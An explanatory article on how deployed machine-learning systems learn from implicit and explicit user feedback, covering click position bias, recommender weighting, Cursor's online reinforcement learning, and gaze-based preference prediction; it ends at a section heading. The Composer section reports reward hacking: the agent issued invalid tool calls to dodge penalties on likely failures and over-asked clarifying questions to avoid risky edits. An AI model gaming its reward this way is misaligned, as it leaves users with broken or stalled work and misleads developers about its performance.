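# Implicit and explicit user feedback for improving deployed machine-learning systems, and what happens when people are pressured to give it

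## What is the difference between implicit and explicit feedback?

Developers usually keep changing machine-learning systems after release, and much of their evidence comes from users. Implicit feedback is information about a system's output that developers infer from what users do for their own purposes, such as clicking a search result or accepting a suggested line of code. Explicit feedback is a judgement or correction that a user gives to evaluate the output, such as a star rating or a note explaining what was wrong with an answer. The distinction took shape in research on search engines and recommender systems, and developers now apply it to chatbots, coding assistants and other products built on large language models.

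Doctors who use medical note-taking software can give both kinds of feedback within a few minutes. The software records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects before signing it into the patient's record. The doctor might delete a wrong dose, add a blood result and turn the bullet points into sentences. The difference between the draft and the signed note is implicit feedback, because the doctor made the changes to get the record right rather than to improve the software. The signature is also implicit feedback, because it shows that the doctor left the rest of the draft unchanged. Abridge, a company that sells such software, also puts a star rating and a comment field at the bottom of each note, and whatever the doctor enters there is explicit feedback. A chatbot would provide one more signal, the user's follow-up message, which may show whether the previous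 answer was satisfactory.

The star rating applies to the whole note, so it doesn't show which lines prompted it. The edits show exactly which words the doctor changed, but doctors make changes for various reasons that the edits don't record. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 medical encounters from a product of this kind and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor may add a laboratory result that the software never received. This improves the record but doesn't correct a mistake that the model could have avoided.

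### Where the line falls

Companies and researchers agree on the easy cases but use different tests for the rest. Microsoft's design guidance defines explicit feedback as information that a user intentionally provides to improve the system, and implicit feedback as what the system gathers from the user's actions. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, call a judgement explicit only if the person knows that the system will treat it as a judgement. *User Feedback*, a guideline from the business software company SAP, classifies feedback by whether it interrupts the user's task. Explicit feedback does, whether the user stops to give it or the system stops the user to ask, while implicit feedback accumulates as the user works.

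The doctor's star rating is explicit under all three tests. Her edit is implicit under the intent and interruption tests, since correcting the note is the task. Its status under the knowledge test depends on what she has been told. Once she knows that the company treats her edits as judgments of the draft, they start to look explicit, even if she edits exactly as before. Skipping a song can also be implicit or explicit. Most listeners skip because they want to hear something else, but a listener who has worked out that skips affect recommendations may skip a song to influence them, and that skip is explicit by Microsoft's test.

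The tests give conflicting classifications of the message "that's wrong", typed to a chatbot. The user sends it to get a better answer, which makes it implicit by intent. But the user also knows that the chatbot will take it as criticism, which makes it explicit by knowledge, and sending it interrupts nothing. Researchers also label such messages differently. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, gave those words as an example of an explicit cue, and called such feedback "naturally occurring" because nobody had asked for it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same categories, re-annotated many of the same conversations and called what they found implicit user feedback.

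Part of this disagreement is about what "implicit" describes. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates a person's intent from how they express it. A button press is explicit in form because software can use the value directly, but a spoken complaint is implicit in form, even when the speaker clearly intends it as feedback, because a statistical model first has to turn the words into a number.

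Even a deliberate tap can count as either implicit or explicit feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), who work on Meta's AI chatbot, describe a heart reaction as an implicit signal, although the user adds it by holding a finger on an answer and choosing the emoji. Apple's *Explicit feedback* gives a reason for that usage. Apple reserves "explicit" for responses to a specific request from the app, so marking a favourite or reacting with an emotion counts as implicit. SAP lists rating a result among the actions that software can track implicitly, which is hard to reconcile with its own test. Google's *Feedback + Control* uses the term "dual feedback" for acts such as a public "like", which both communicates something to other people and supplies data to a recommender.

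The most useful way to distinguish implicit from explicit feedback is probably by the user's purpose, because purpose predicts what can go wrong. Implicit feedback comes from people acting for their own ends, so the developer has to guess what they thought of the output. People who give explicit feedback set out to evaluate the output and state an opinion, but they may not have formed it carefully, and few other users may share it. The drawback of this distinction is that logs don't record purpose. Han and colleagues noticed that users often add a heart to end a conversation warmly, which is closer to saying goodbye than to rating the output, but the recorded tap is identical in both cases. Follow-up messages mix both purposes so thoroughly that it is safer to treat them as a separate category.

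*Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, Kelly and Teevan's 2003 survey of thirty papers, reports that systems can collect large amounts of implicit feedback by watching what users do, with no effort from the users, but that researchers generally thought it less accurate than asking users directly. For example, a page may stay on screen while nobody is reading it.

| | Implicit feedback | Explicit feedback |
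|---|---|---|
| Volume | High; it accumulates with ordinary use | Low; users seldom stop to give it |
| Cost to the user | No extra effort, though some loss of privacy | Time and attention |
| Detail | From a single click to a full rewrite, without the reason | From a single rating to a written correction, sometimes with the reason |
| Typical error | Developers misread the motive, or take inaction for dislike | Those who answer differ from those who do not, or answer without care |

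### How free the user is to decline

Explicit feedback also varies in whether the user could have declined to give it. Feedback is volunteered when a user reports something unprompted, and invited when the user answers a request that they could have ignored. For example, Suki, another maker of medical note-taking software, tells developers to offer a 1-to-5 rating once the note is ready and to let the clinician approve and save the note without rating it. Volunteered and invited feedback together make up voluntary feedback, which is explicit feedback that the user could decline to give without penalty.

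Rewards change the choice to give feedback, because people who decline go without the reward. Google lists cash and status badges among the usual incentives, and warns that payment may lower the quality of the feedback and weaken people's own motives for giving it. People can also be rewarded for sharing records of their behaviour, as well as their opinions. WildChat, one of the conversation collections that Liu and colleagues studied, came from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat logs.

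Repeated requests, where refusing one prompt only postpones the next, are further along the scale. An early browser experiment that Kelly and Teevan describe came close to this. The browser asked 75 students to rate each web page as they were about to leave it, and they rated 1,823 of 2,267 pages (80%). Required feedback, which the user must give before continuing or finishing, is at the far end. In a 1994 study they also describe, eight people had to read every article posted to their newsgroups for six weeks and rate their interest in it.

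To interpret an answer, a developer needs to know where it falls on this scale. Metz and colleagues point out that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down probably reflects a strong reaction, since the user went out of their way to give it, whereas a reply to a direct question may reflect a mild one. Google adds that people who cannot avoid a request may give a meaningless response. This is a careless answer, which a person gives to get past the request without judging the output.

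Implicit feedback may also not be freely given. SAP notes that users are not aware when software collects it. People who do not know about the logging feel no pressure and behave as they normally would, but they have had no chance to refuse. Even people who know about it cannot always refuse. The doctor has to correct the note before signing it, so she produces edits whether or not she wants the company to have them. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 crowd workers' mouse movements and, through webcams, where on the screen they looked as they read a chatbot's answers. A reader can decline to rate an answer but can hardly read it without moving their eyes. Google advises asking permission before collecting behavioural data and letting users opt out of the logging.

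### How feedback reaches a model

Some uses of feedback don't change the model. A team can monitor quality by tracking ratings or acceptance rates and reading comments for recurring complaints. Teams can also use feedback to choose which of several versions to release. In an A/B test, developers assign users at random to different versions and compare the results. Han and colleagues ran one with three versions of Meta's chatbot, each answering at least a million prompts. The two versions they had trained to attract hearts received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the version without that training.

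Retraining adjusts a model's internal parameters to fit new examples. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes three ways developers can use the same edit for retraining. They can treat the edited text as an example to imitate, as the preferred version when paired with the original draft, or as the basis for a score.

Jeong and colleagues tested what happens when models are trained to imitate clinicians' edits to hospital summaries. Real edited notes are private, so they simulated the edits using data from 5,821 admissions, with the summaries clinicians had written as a guide. They then trained three models on the edited texts. All three came closer to what clinicians write, but they also produced more statements that the patient's records did not support. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94. When the researchers first removed the edits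 that the records could not support, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Using synthetic edits limits how far the exact figures apply to a working clinic, but training a model to reproduce facts it was never shown teaches it to make facts up, whether the edits are synthetic or real.

Reinforcement learning works from scores. The model produces an output, a rule converts the user's reaction into a number, and training shifts the model towards outputs that earn higher numbers. This number, which training tries to increase, is the reward signal. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they used it in Cursor, a code editor that predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. In their simplified example an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If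 *p* is the probability that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%. Below that, the model does better by showing nothing. The version they trained, with a more elaborate reward, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Some of that rise may come simply from holding back weak suggestions, which is what the reward encourages.

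Cursor's system handles more than 400 million requests a day, so reactions are plentiful. Where reactions are scarce, developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an output, and use its predictions as the reward signal. Only about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages receive a heart. Han and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the probability that an answer would receive one, and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The predictions were also useful for choosing between versions of the chatbot, because across ten earlier models they had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes live tests had recorded in how often users gave hearts. Data on users' behaviour can also improve a reward model. Chang and colleagues added mouse and gaze data to a model that used only the text of the answers,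 which raised its accuracy in predicting users' preferences from 55% to 64%.

Personalisation changes one user's results without affecting anyone else's. *Promptile* (2026) describes a tool that suggests reusable prompt fragments, records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each one, and uses these responses to rank later suggestions. The email assistant in *DoubleAgents* (2025) keeps short written summaries of a user's edits, such as a note that the user changed "Best regards" to "Thanks".

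Developers also have to decide which feedback applies only to the person who gave it and which should change the model for everyone. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan has not shown that all pasta recipes should be vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), who give this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to sort critical remarks from real conversations. It classified 47.9% of them as applicable to anyone asking the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its classifications. Doctors' edits were harder to sort. Jeong and colleagues built an automatic tagger that, when labeling whether an edit reflected personal taste, matched the experts in 13 of 25 cases. The experts were unanimous in only 16.

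Any of these routes can introduce selection bias, the error that arises because people who give feedback differ from those who do not. Microsoft warns that people with moderate views often leave no rating, so an average of the ratings can misrepresent the users as a whole. Implicit feedback depends on the occasion as well as the person. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give the example of users who often copy a good factual answer into a document but seldom copy a reply from a casual chat, however much they liked it. They write this as *Y* = *Y*\* × *T*, where *Y*\* is 1 if the user liked the answer, *T* is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it, and *Y*, the only quantity in the log, is 1 if the user copied it. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that nobody copies an answer they dislike.

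Suppose users like 80% of factual answers and 80% of chat replies. They copy half of the factual answers they like, one in twenty of the chat replies they like, and nothing they dislike. The logged copying rates will be 40% and 4%, even though the responses are equally good. A developer who counts every uncopied response as a failure will be wrong about two-thirds of the uncopied factual answers and nearly four-fifths of the uncopied chat replies.

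## How does a system learn from what users do?

A click on a search result shows that the result looked better to the user than the alternatives they noticed, not that it was good. A missing click is harder to interpret. The user may have read the result's summary and disliked it, or may never have looked that far down the page.

Users also stop clicking once they have what they need. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Among searches with at least one click, about two-thirds had a single click, a third had two, and 1.2% had more. Most results on a page were relevant, so users left many good results unclicked.

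Treating those results as rejected can make rankings much worse. Yu and colleagues trained ranking models on the same clicks in several ways and compared the rankings with experts' judgements of relevance, using nDCG, a measure on which a perfect ordering scores 1. A model trained on raw clicks scored 0.495 for the first ten results. Another method, which took a missing click as stronger evidence of dislike when the user had probably looked at the result, scored 0.409. That is worse than the 0.477 scored by BM25, a standard formula that only matches words in the query to words on the page.

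Recommender systems face the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody has tried more than a tiny share of the catalogue. In 2008 Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, proposed separating what the system believes about a user's taste from how strongly it believes it. Let *r* be the number of times a user has watched a programme. The preference is 1 if *r* is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the confidence in that preference is

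*c* = 1 + *αr*,

where *α* is a constant that the developer chooses. During training, the model predicts the preference for every pair of user and programme, and the confidence multiplies the penalty for each error. With *α* set to 10, a programme that someone has watched five times has a confidence of 51, and one they have never watched has a confidence of 1. The model therefore works hard to explain what people watched, and gives up easily on what they didn't.

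A second version of the formula replaces *r* with a logarithm, so that each repeat counts for less than the one before. With the same *α*, fifty viewings then give roughly twice the confidence of five, instead of almost ten times as much under the simple version. This seems more realistic, because a fiftieth viewing adds little evidence about a person's taste.

This scheme gives the same weak 0 to a programme the viewer considered and declined as to one that never appeared on their screen. To tell the two apart, a developer needs to know which programmes the viewer saw.

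### Correcting for position

Joachims, Granka and colleagues, in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2017, a reprint of a 2005 paper), tracked people's eyes as they searched the web and compared their clicks with manual relevance judgements. They concluded that clicks are informative but biased. A click is poor evidence that a result is good in absolute terms, but reasonable evidence that the user preferred it to particular alternatives. For example, people tend to read from the top, so someone who skips the second result and clicks the third has probably looked at both and thought the third looked better.

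On phones, a click on a lower result may not mean that the user rejected the results above it. Yu and colleagues trained separate models on searches with a single click, with one model for each click position. The models trained on clicks on the first or fourth result did better than those trained on clicks on the second or third. The researchers suggest this is because a phone screen typically fits three results. A user who scrolls down to the fourth has probably dismissed the three above it, whereas a user who taps the second may have tapped one of several good results in view.

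Position bias is the tendency to choose an item because of where it appears. The usual way to correct for it starts from the position-based click model, which *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) uses in its treatment of search. The model assumes that users click a result only if they examine it and find it relevant, and that the chance of examining it depends only on its position:

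P(click) = P(examine) × P(relevant).

Wang and colleagues' formula for copied chatbot answers has the same form. If a developer knows the probability that users examine each position, P(examine), they can undo the bias by counting each click as 1/P(examine) clicks. This is called inverse-propensity weighting.

Suppose a search engine shows two results 100 times each. Users always examine the first and click it 20 times. They examine the second only a quarter of the time and click it 10 times. The raw counts make the first result look twice as good. Dividing each count by the fraction of times users examined the result gives 20 for the first and 40 for the second. The second should rank higher because users clicked it 10 of the 25 times they examined it, compared with 20 of 100 for the first.

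The answer depends heavily on the examination rate. If users had examined the second result half the time, its corrected count would be 20 and the two results would tie. Developers usually can't track users' eye movements, so they estimate the rate from the logs. One method is to find results that have appeared in more than one position for the same query, perhaps because the company was testing two ranking systems, and compare their click rates in each position.

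Weighting also magnifies random variation. Over 100 displays, the second result's clicks would typically vary by about three in either direction by chance, or about twelve after multiplying by four. The first result's count would vary by only about four. At a position that one user in a hundred examines, a single click would count as a hundred. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) identifies this variance as an obstacle to using the method in practice. A common remedy is to cap the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but leaves some of the bias at the bottom of the page uncorrected.

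### Whether the corrections work on real logs

In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) developed inverse-propensity weighting for training search rankings and reported that it substantially improved results on a working search engine. Most later academic evidence came from simulations, in which researchers took pages with expert relevance ratings and generated artificial clicks from a model of user behaviour. The corrections did well, but the model was often the same position-based one that they assume, so the simulations were a weak test of them.

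Baidu's release of logs from 1.2 billion search sessions allowed a harder test. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) trained models on part of this data and checked their rankings against expert ratings for 6,985 queries. They first confirmed that there was a position bias to correct, as four estimation methods all showed that users examined the top positions far more than the rest. Models that accounted for position also predicted clicks consistently better than those that didn't.

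However, their rankings were seldom much better. When Hager and colleagues trained small models on ready-made descriptions of each page, the corrections slightly improved the rankings in some cases and worsened them in others. The choice of training objective and page descriptions mattered far more. BM25, the word-matching formula, beat all the click-trained models in that comparison.

Hager and colleagues got more erratic results when they trained whole language models on the clicks. They scored the models with DCG, which adds up the experts' ratings of the first ten results and gives the top ones more weight. A random ordering scores about 6.7. The best of six models was trained on raw clicks and scored 8.5. Adding inverse-propensity weighting to the same objective lowered the score to 7.5. With a simpler objective that evaluated each result separately, a different correction raised the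 score from 7.3 to 7.5.

Later work on the same logs has found improvements, but not from position weighting alone. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, position weighting scored 0.493 on nDCG, slightly below the 0.495 for raw clicks. Their method reached 0.502 by also estimating how likely a search was to attract any click. Users are more likely to click something when a page has many good results, but they also leave more good results unclicked, so the method gives such pages less weight. *RewardRank* (2025) describes a model that learns which whole lists of results attract a click, and reports a DCG of 8.42, against 7.88 for the better of two position-weighted methods. But LambdaRank, which used raw clicks in Hager and colleagues' tests, scored 8.23 in the same comparison, so most of the advantage over position weighting was available without any correction.

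Part of the trouble may be that good search engines produce logs that are hard to learn from. Many companies use a two-tower model, in which one neural network scores an item's relevance and another scores the effect of its position. Training adds the two scores and converts the sum into a probability of a click, and the company then ranks results by the relevance score alone. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) show in *Unidentified and Confounded?* when this training can separate the two effects. Suppose one page always appears first. A position score of 2 and a relevance score of −1 predict the same clicks as a position score of 0 and a relevance score of 1, because both pairs add up to 1. However many clicks the company collects, it cannot tell whether the page is mediocre and helped by its position or good and unaffected by it.

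Seeing the same page in different positions would settle the question, and seeing similar pages in different positions would approximately settle it. An engine that reliably puts the best page first produces few such cases. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke also found, partly through simulations, that even logs with enough variation can be misleading. If the model describes user behaviour imperfectly and its errors depend on where the engine tends to place pages, the engine's past choices amplify those errors. A developer can create variation by shuffling some results at random, but this gives some users slightly worse results.

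This may not fully explain what happened with Baidu. Hager and colleagues thought position and relevance could probably be separated there, since their four estimates of position bias agreed. They noted that the experts had rated pages from among the top 1,000 candidates, while the clicks came only from the first ten. They also suggested that experts and users may want different things from a search. If so, a correction could help users without bringing the rankings closer to the experts' ratings.

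Live tests do not rely on experts. Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Isotonic Layer*, tried two corrections on LinkedIn's feed. The first gave the model each post's position during training but hid it at random 15% of the time, so that the model would not come to rely on it. It produced no significant gain. The second trained two outputs together, one that adjusted its predictions for position and device and one that ignored both, and ranked posts using only the latter. Weekly use by subscribers rose by 0.63% and total sessions by 0.06%. Both gains were statistically significant, and even the smaller one represents many visits on a service of LinkedIn's size, but neither suggests that position bias had been badly distorting the feed. Overall, the evidence supports testing a correction on live users rather than treating it as a standard step that makes click data safe.

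Besides position, people's habits affect whether they act. Some people like almost everything they see. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, on Instagram, a model's predictions of whether someone would like a post had a correlation of 0.69 with how often that person had liked posts in the past. Much of the prediction therefore reflected the viewer's habits rather than the post. For follows, the correlation was only 0.15.

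Chen and colleagues argue that a system should use both the predicted chance that a person will like a post and how far that chance exceeds the person's usual rate. Suppose one viewer likes 40% of posts and has a 42% chance of liking the next one, while another likes 2% and has a 10% chance. The second viewer's prediction is further above their usual rate, which suggests that the post suits them unusually well. But the first viewer's likes are real too, and a system that counted only the excess would nearly ignore them. Instagram therefore scores each post on the raw prediction and, with a separate weight, on how far it exceeds a baseline. In live experiments with six such signals, Chen and colleagues compared using both parts with using either alone. Of 26 comparisons, 17 significantly favoured using both and one significantly favoured a single part. The experiments measured forms of use,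 and more use is not always better for the people using the app.

### When to make a suggestion

Cursor Tab, the code editor's suggestion system, has no list of results to correct for, but its developers have to decide when it should suggest anything at all. Their simplified rewards of 0.75 and −0.25 put the threshold at a 25% chance of acceptance. More generally, if an acceptance earns *a*, a rejection costs *b* and silence earns nothing, a suggestion with probability *p* of acceptance is worth showing when

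*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Developers can therefore set any threshold. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would move it to 50%, so the system would interrupt less often. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

A simpler design would leave the model unchanged and filter its output. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, which found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's developers wanted the model itself to stop producing poor suggestions, since it already had a far richer representation of the code than any short list of facts.

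They reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. The new model would make 79, and programmers would accept about 38% of them, or about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Programmers would get as much useful help as before, with fewer distractions.

Nearly all of the rise could have come from showing fewer suggestions. If the old model had withheld 21 of every 100 suggestions, all of them ones that nobody would have accepted, its acceptance rate would have risen by 27% with no other change.

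The form of reinforcement learning that Cursor uses is called a policy gradient. The model makes somewhat random choices, and the direction in which training then adjusts it is

∇*J* = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)],

where *s* is the state of the programmer's code, *a* is what the model does, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model does it, and *R* is the reward. The E stands for an average over the choices that the current model makes.

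The data has to come from the current model because of that average. Suppose a model completes the current line 90% of the time and proposes rewriting a whole function the other 10%. After an update, it proposes a rewrite half the time. The old log has nine reactions to completions for every reaction to a rewrite, so it reflects a mixture users no longer see. It also has no reactions to any new kind of rewrite from the updated model. A developer could reweight the old records to match the new mixture, but the rare cases would carry very large weights, as clicks at the bottom of a search page do. Cursor instead releases each new version to users and gathers fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

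Even with fresh data, if the model stops making some type of suggestion altogether, programmers have no chance to accept one, so the log contains no evidence that stopping was a mistake. The randomness in the method helps because the model still occasionally makes suggestions it ranks low.

### An agent that changes every few hours

A programmer might accept a suggestion, see that the code is wrong and delete it a minute later. Cursor therefore also measures whether edits made by Composer, its coding agent, stay in the code. Composer can read files, run commands and edit a project at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how they train the agent on users' reactions.

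Each round begins with one version of the model in use. Cursor's software records how people respond and converts billions of tokens (the fragments of text and code that the model processes) into rewards. The developers then calculate how to adjust the model. They test the adjusted version, including on some tests drawn from real coding work, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. If it passes, they release it. The round takes about five hours, so users can use several versions in a day.

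The main reason to train on live users is that people are hard to simulate. Developers can build a convincing copy of a computer for an agent to practise on, but simulated users who change their minds or give vague instructions will differ from real ones in ways that are hard to predict. Live training removes that source of error, but the rewards are noisy and each round needs a lot of data before any improvement shows.

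In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the version trained this way made edits that persisted 2.28% more often, drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responded with 10.3% less delay. These improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report the underlying rates, the margins of error, or everything that goes into the reward. If the reward includes persisting edits and dissatisfied messages, the test shows that training improved what it was meant to improve. That is weaker evidence than an improvement on a separate measure, such as the number of bugs found later.

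Training also produced behavior that increased the reward without helping users, which is called reward hacking. Both cases that Jackson and colleagues describe came from gaps in how the system counted failure.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a correctly formatted instruction called a tool call. The developers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, which is reasonable if such errors are accidents, but it meant that an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a valid attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call brings no penalty. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

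In the other case, Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, while a question carried no such risk. Some of those questions would have been useful, since a good programmer also asks before acting on an ambiguous request. But because of a quirk in the reward, editing never became the better choice again, and without a fix the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. The developers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

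Both hacks gave the model a safe option, as silence does in Cursor Tab. Tab's designers deliberately gave silence a reward of 0, knowing that a suggestion would become the better choice once its chance of being accepted rose above 25%, but they created Composer's safe option by accident. A developer who trains on user behaviour can look for this problem in advance by checking what reward the model would get for doing nothing, for failing in a way that isn't logged, and for handing the work back to the user.

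Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit every step between the user's reaction and the reward. But they argue that a hack is also "harder for the model to get away with". A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will react badly, so each attempted hack alerts developers to a flaw in the training setup.

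Their own examples give this argument limited support. The developers discovered the needless questions through monitoring, not through user complaints. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the broken tool calls, but training could not have used users' annoyance to fix them, because the system was discarding the examples in which that annoyance would have appeared. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and raising the reward is a hack only when it doesn't.

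Odd habits also emerged in simulated training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a later model by reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real sessions. The model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, or using only the command line and none of its other tools. As before, developers caught the problem by monitoring the model's behaviour, and they add rewards to discourage such habits when they see them.

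Unlike simulated users, real users also behave in ways that the reward doesn't count, and developers can compare that behavior with the reward. If the reward rises while people abandon more sessions or undo more work, something is wrong. This comparison only helps if somebody makes it, and it won't expose a hack that users enjoy. Until developers notice a hack, users have to put up with the broken calls and pointless questions. The five-hour cycle can deliver the next hack as quickly as it delivers a fix.

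The cycle also depends on quick reactions. Most Composer users now respond within an hour of an edit. As agents take on longer jobs, Jackson and colleagues expect people to check in only every few hours or less. There will be fewer reactions to learn from, but each should be clearer because the user will be judging finished work instead of a single edit.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Users take fewer obvious actions with chatbots than with search engines or code editors. They seldom click the links in an answer, and may read a good answer and leave without doing anything that the log records. Chang and colleagues therefore studied how people read. In their study, 59 crowd workers asked 1,336 questions about topics from Wikipedia while the website logged their mouse and gaze signals about ten times a second.

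In just over half of the tasks, the worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better. Chang and colleagues reduced each recording to measurements, such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point the worker reached, and trained a model to predict the worker's choice. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. The accuracy figures below come from these 695 comparisons, where guessing would be right about half the time.

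| Information available to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 55–56% |
| Text measurements, mouse and gaze, all features | 61% |
| The 50 most useful features | 64% |
| The 50 most useful features, without gaze | 63% |
| The 50 most useful features, without the mouse | 61% |

The 64% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on, so the selection could have picked up chance patterns in that sample. Using every feature avoids this problem and gives 61%. That is still better than the text alone, but with 695 comparisons, chance can easily move a result by a couple of percentage points.

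The mouse contributed more than the gaze, partly because long answers didn't fit in their boxes and workers had to move the mouse there to scroll. Mouse and gaze followed each other closely on long answers but only weakly on short ones, which people could read without touching the mouse. The signal may therefore depend on the size of the box as well as on what the reader thought. Workers also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, so putting answers side by side brings back a form of position bias.

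Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models to make the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12. Adding mouse data to the predictions increased the gain to 0.35, but adding gaze data as well reduced it to 0.19, perhaps because webcam estimates of gaze are noisy. Human judges checked only 30 questions and one of the eight models.

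Training directly on the workers' stated choices produced a gain of only 0.11. The comparison with training on the predictions was unequal, so it doesn't show that mouse data is a better guide to preferences than stated choices. The predictions came with confidence levels, which let the training concentrate on the clearest cases, while the workers' choices did not. The predictor had also learned from those choices, so the mouse data was useful only because people had first said what they preferred.

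The workers were also an unusual group of readers. Just 27 people completed 80% of the tasks. They were paid, had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, and couldn't ask their next question until they had rated the last answer. Someone who knows they must rate the answers may read both in full to compare them, while an ordinary user might skim for one fact and close the window. A company could collect mouse movements from ordinary users cheaply and, unless it asked permission, without their noticing, but we can't tell from this study how well those movements would predict what these users think.

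## What can a chatbot learn from the user's next message?

Chatbot users rarely click feedback buttons, but many write back. A user who gets a bad answer may complain, ask again or explain what was missing, and a developer can learn more from any of these replies than from a click. Cursor counts the dissatisfied messages that Composer receives, and researchers have trained models on the content of such messages.

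Most of this research uses two public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with about a million conversations. WildChat consists mostly of everyday tasks. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Its conversations are shorter and contain more odd or poorly specified requests, because many visitors came to test the models.

For their 2024 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 223 of the LMSYS conversations and found 101 pieces of feedback, spread over about a third of them. They sorted the feedback into five types.

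| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | After asking for "a quick dinner": "Give me something I can cook in ten minutes" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

Criticism outnumbered praise by ten to one, probably because users may get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but gain nothing by thanking it. Asking for clarification is the mildest criticism, since it suggests the answer was on the right track but left something out. Rephrasing is easy to miss because the user doesn't mention the last answer, so the message looks like a new request to anyone who hasn't read the original request.

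### How often users give feedback

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In LMSYS, 43 of the 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. Across all the WildChat follow-ups, 92% contained feedback.

Other researchers counted far less feedback in the same log. Jin, Xu and colleagues (*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort WildChat messages and classed about 36% of follow-ups as new attempts at the same request with some feedback, and fewer than 2% as praise. Peng, Qi and colleagues (*WildReward*, 2026) used another model to sort 10,000 follow-ups and classed 17% as negative, 1% as positive and the rest as neutral.

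Part of the gap comes from different definitions of feedback. Liu and colleagues counted a request for missing detail as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues counted only messages that clearly expressed a view of the answer. Liu and colleagues' 34 WildChat conversations were also unusually long, with about six user messages each, compared with an average of 2.5 turns in the whole log. People tend to keep going when an answer needs more work, and Jin and colleagues found that 83% of messages after the fifth turn were new attempts with feedback. A developer whose users mostly ask one question and leave should expect much less feedback.

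When there are millions of conversations, a model has to find the feedback in them. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on conversations they had labelled. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found 36% of all the messages that did. Missed feedback is wasted, but a false alarm can do more harm by counting an unrelated message as a complaint about a good answer. Newer models seem more reliable. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b and checked 200 of its labels by hand. Most of the messages it had labelled positive or negative were labelled correctly.

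### Praise and complaints that mislead

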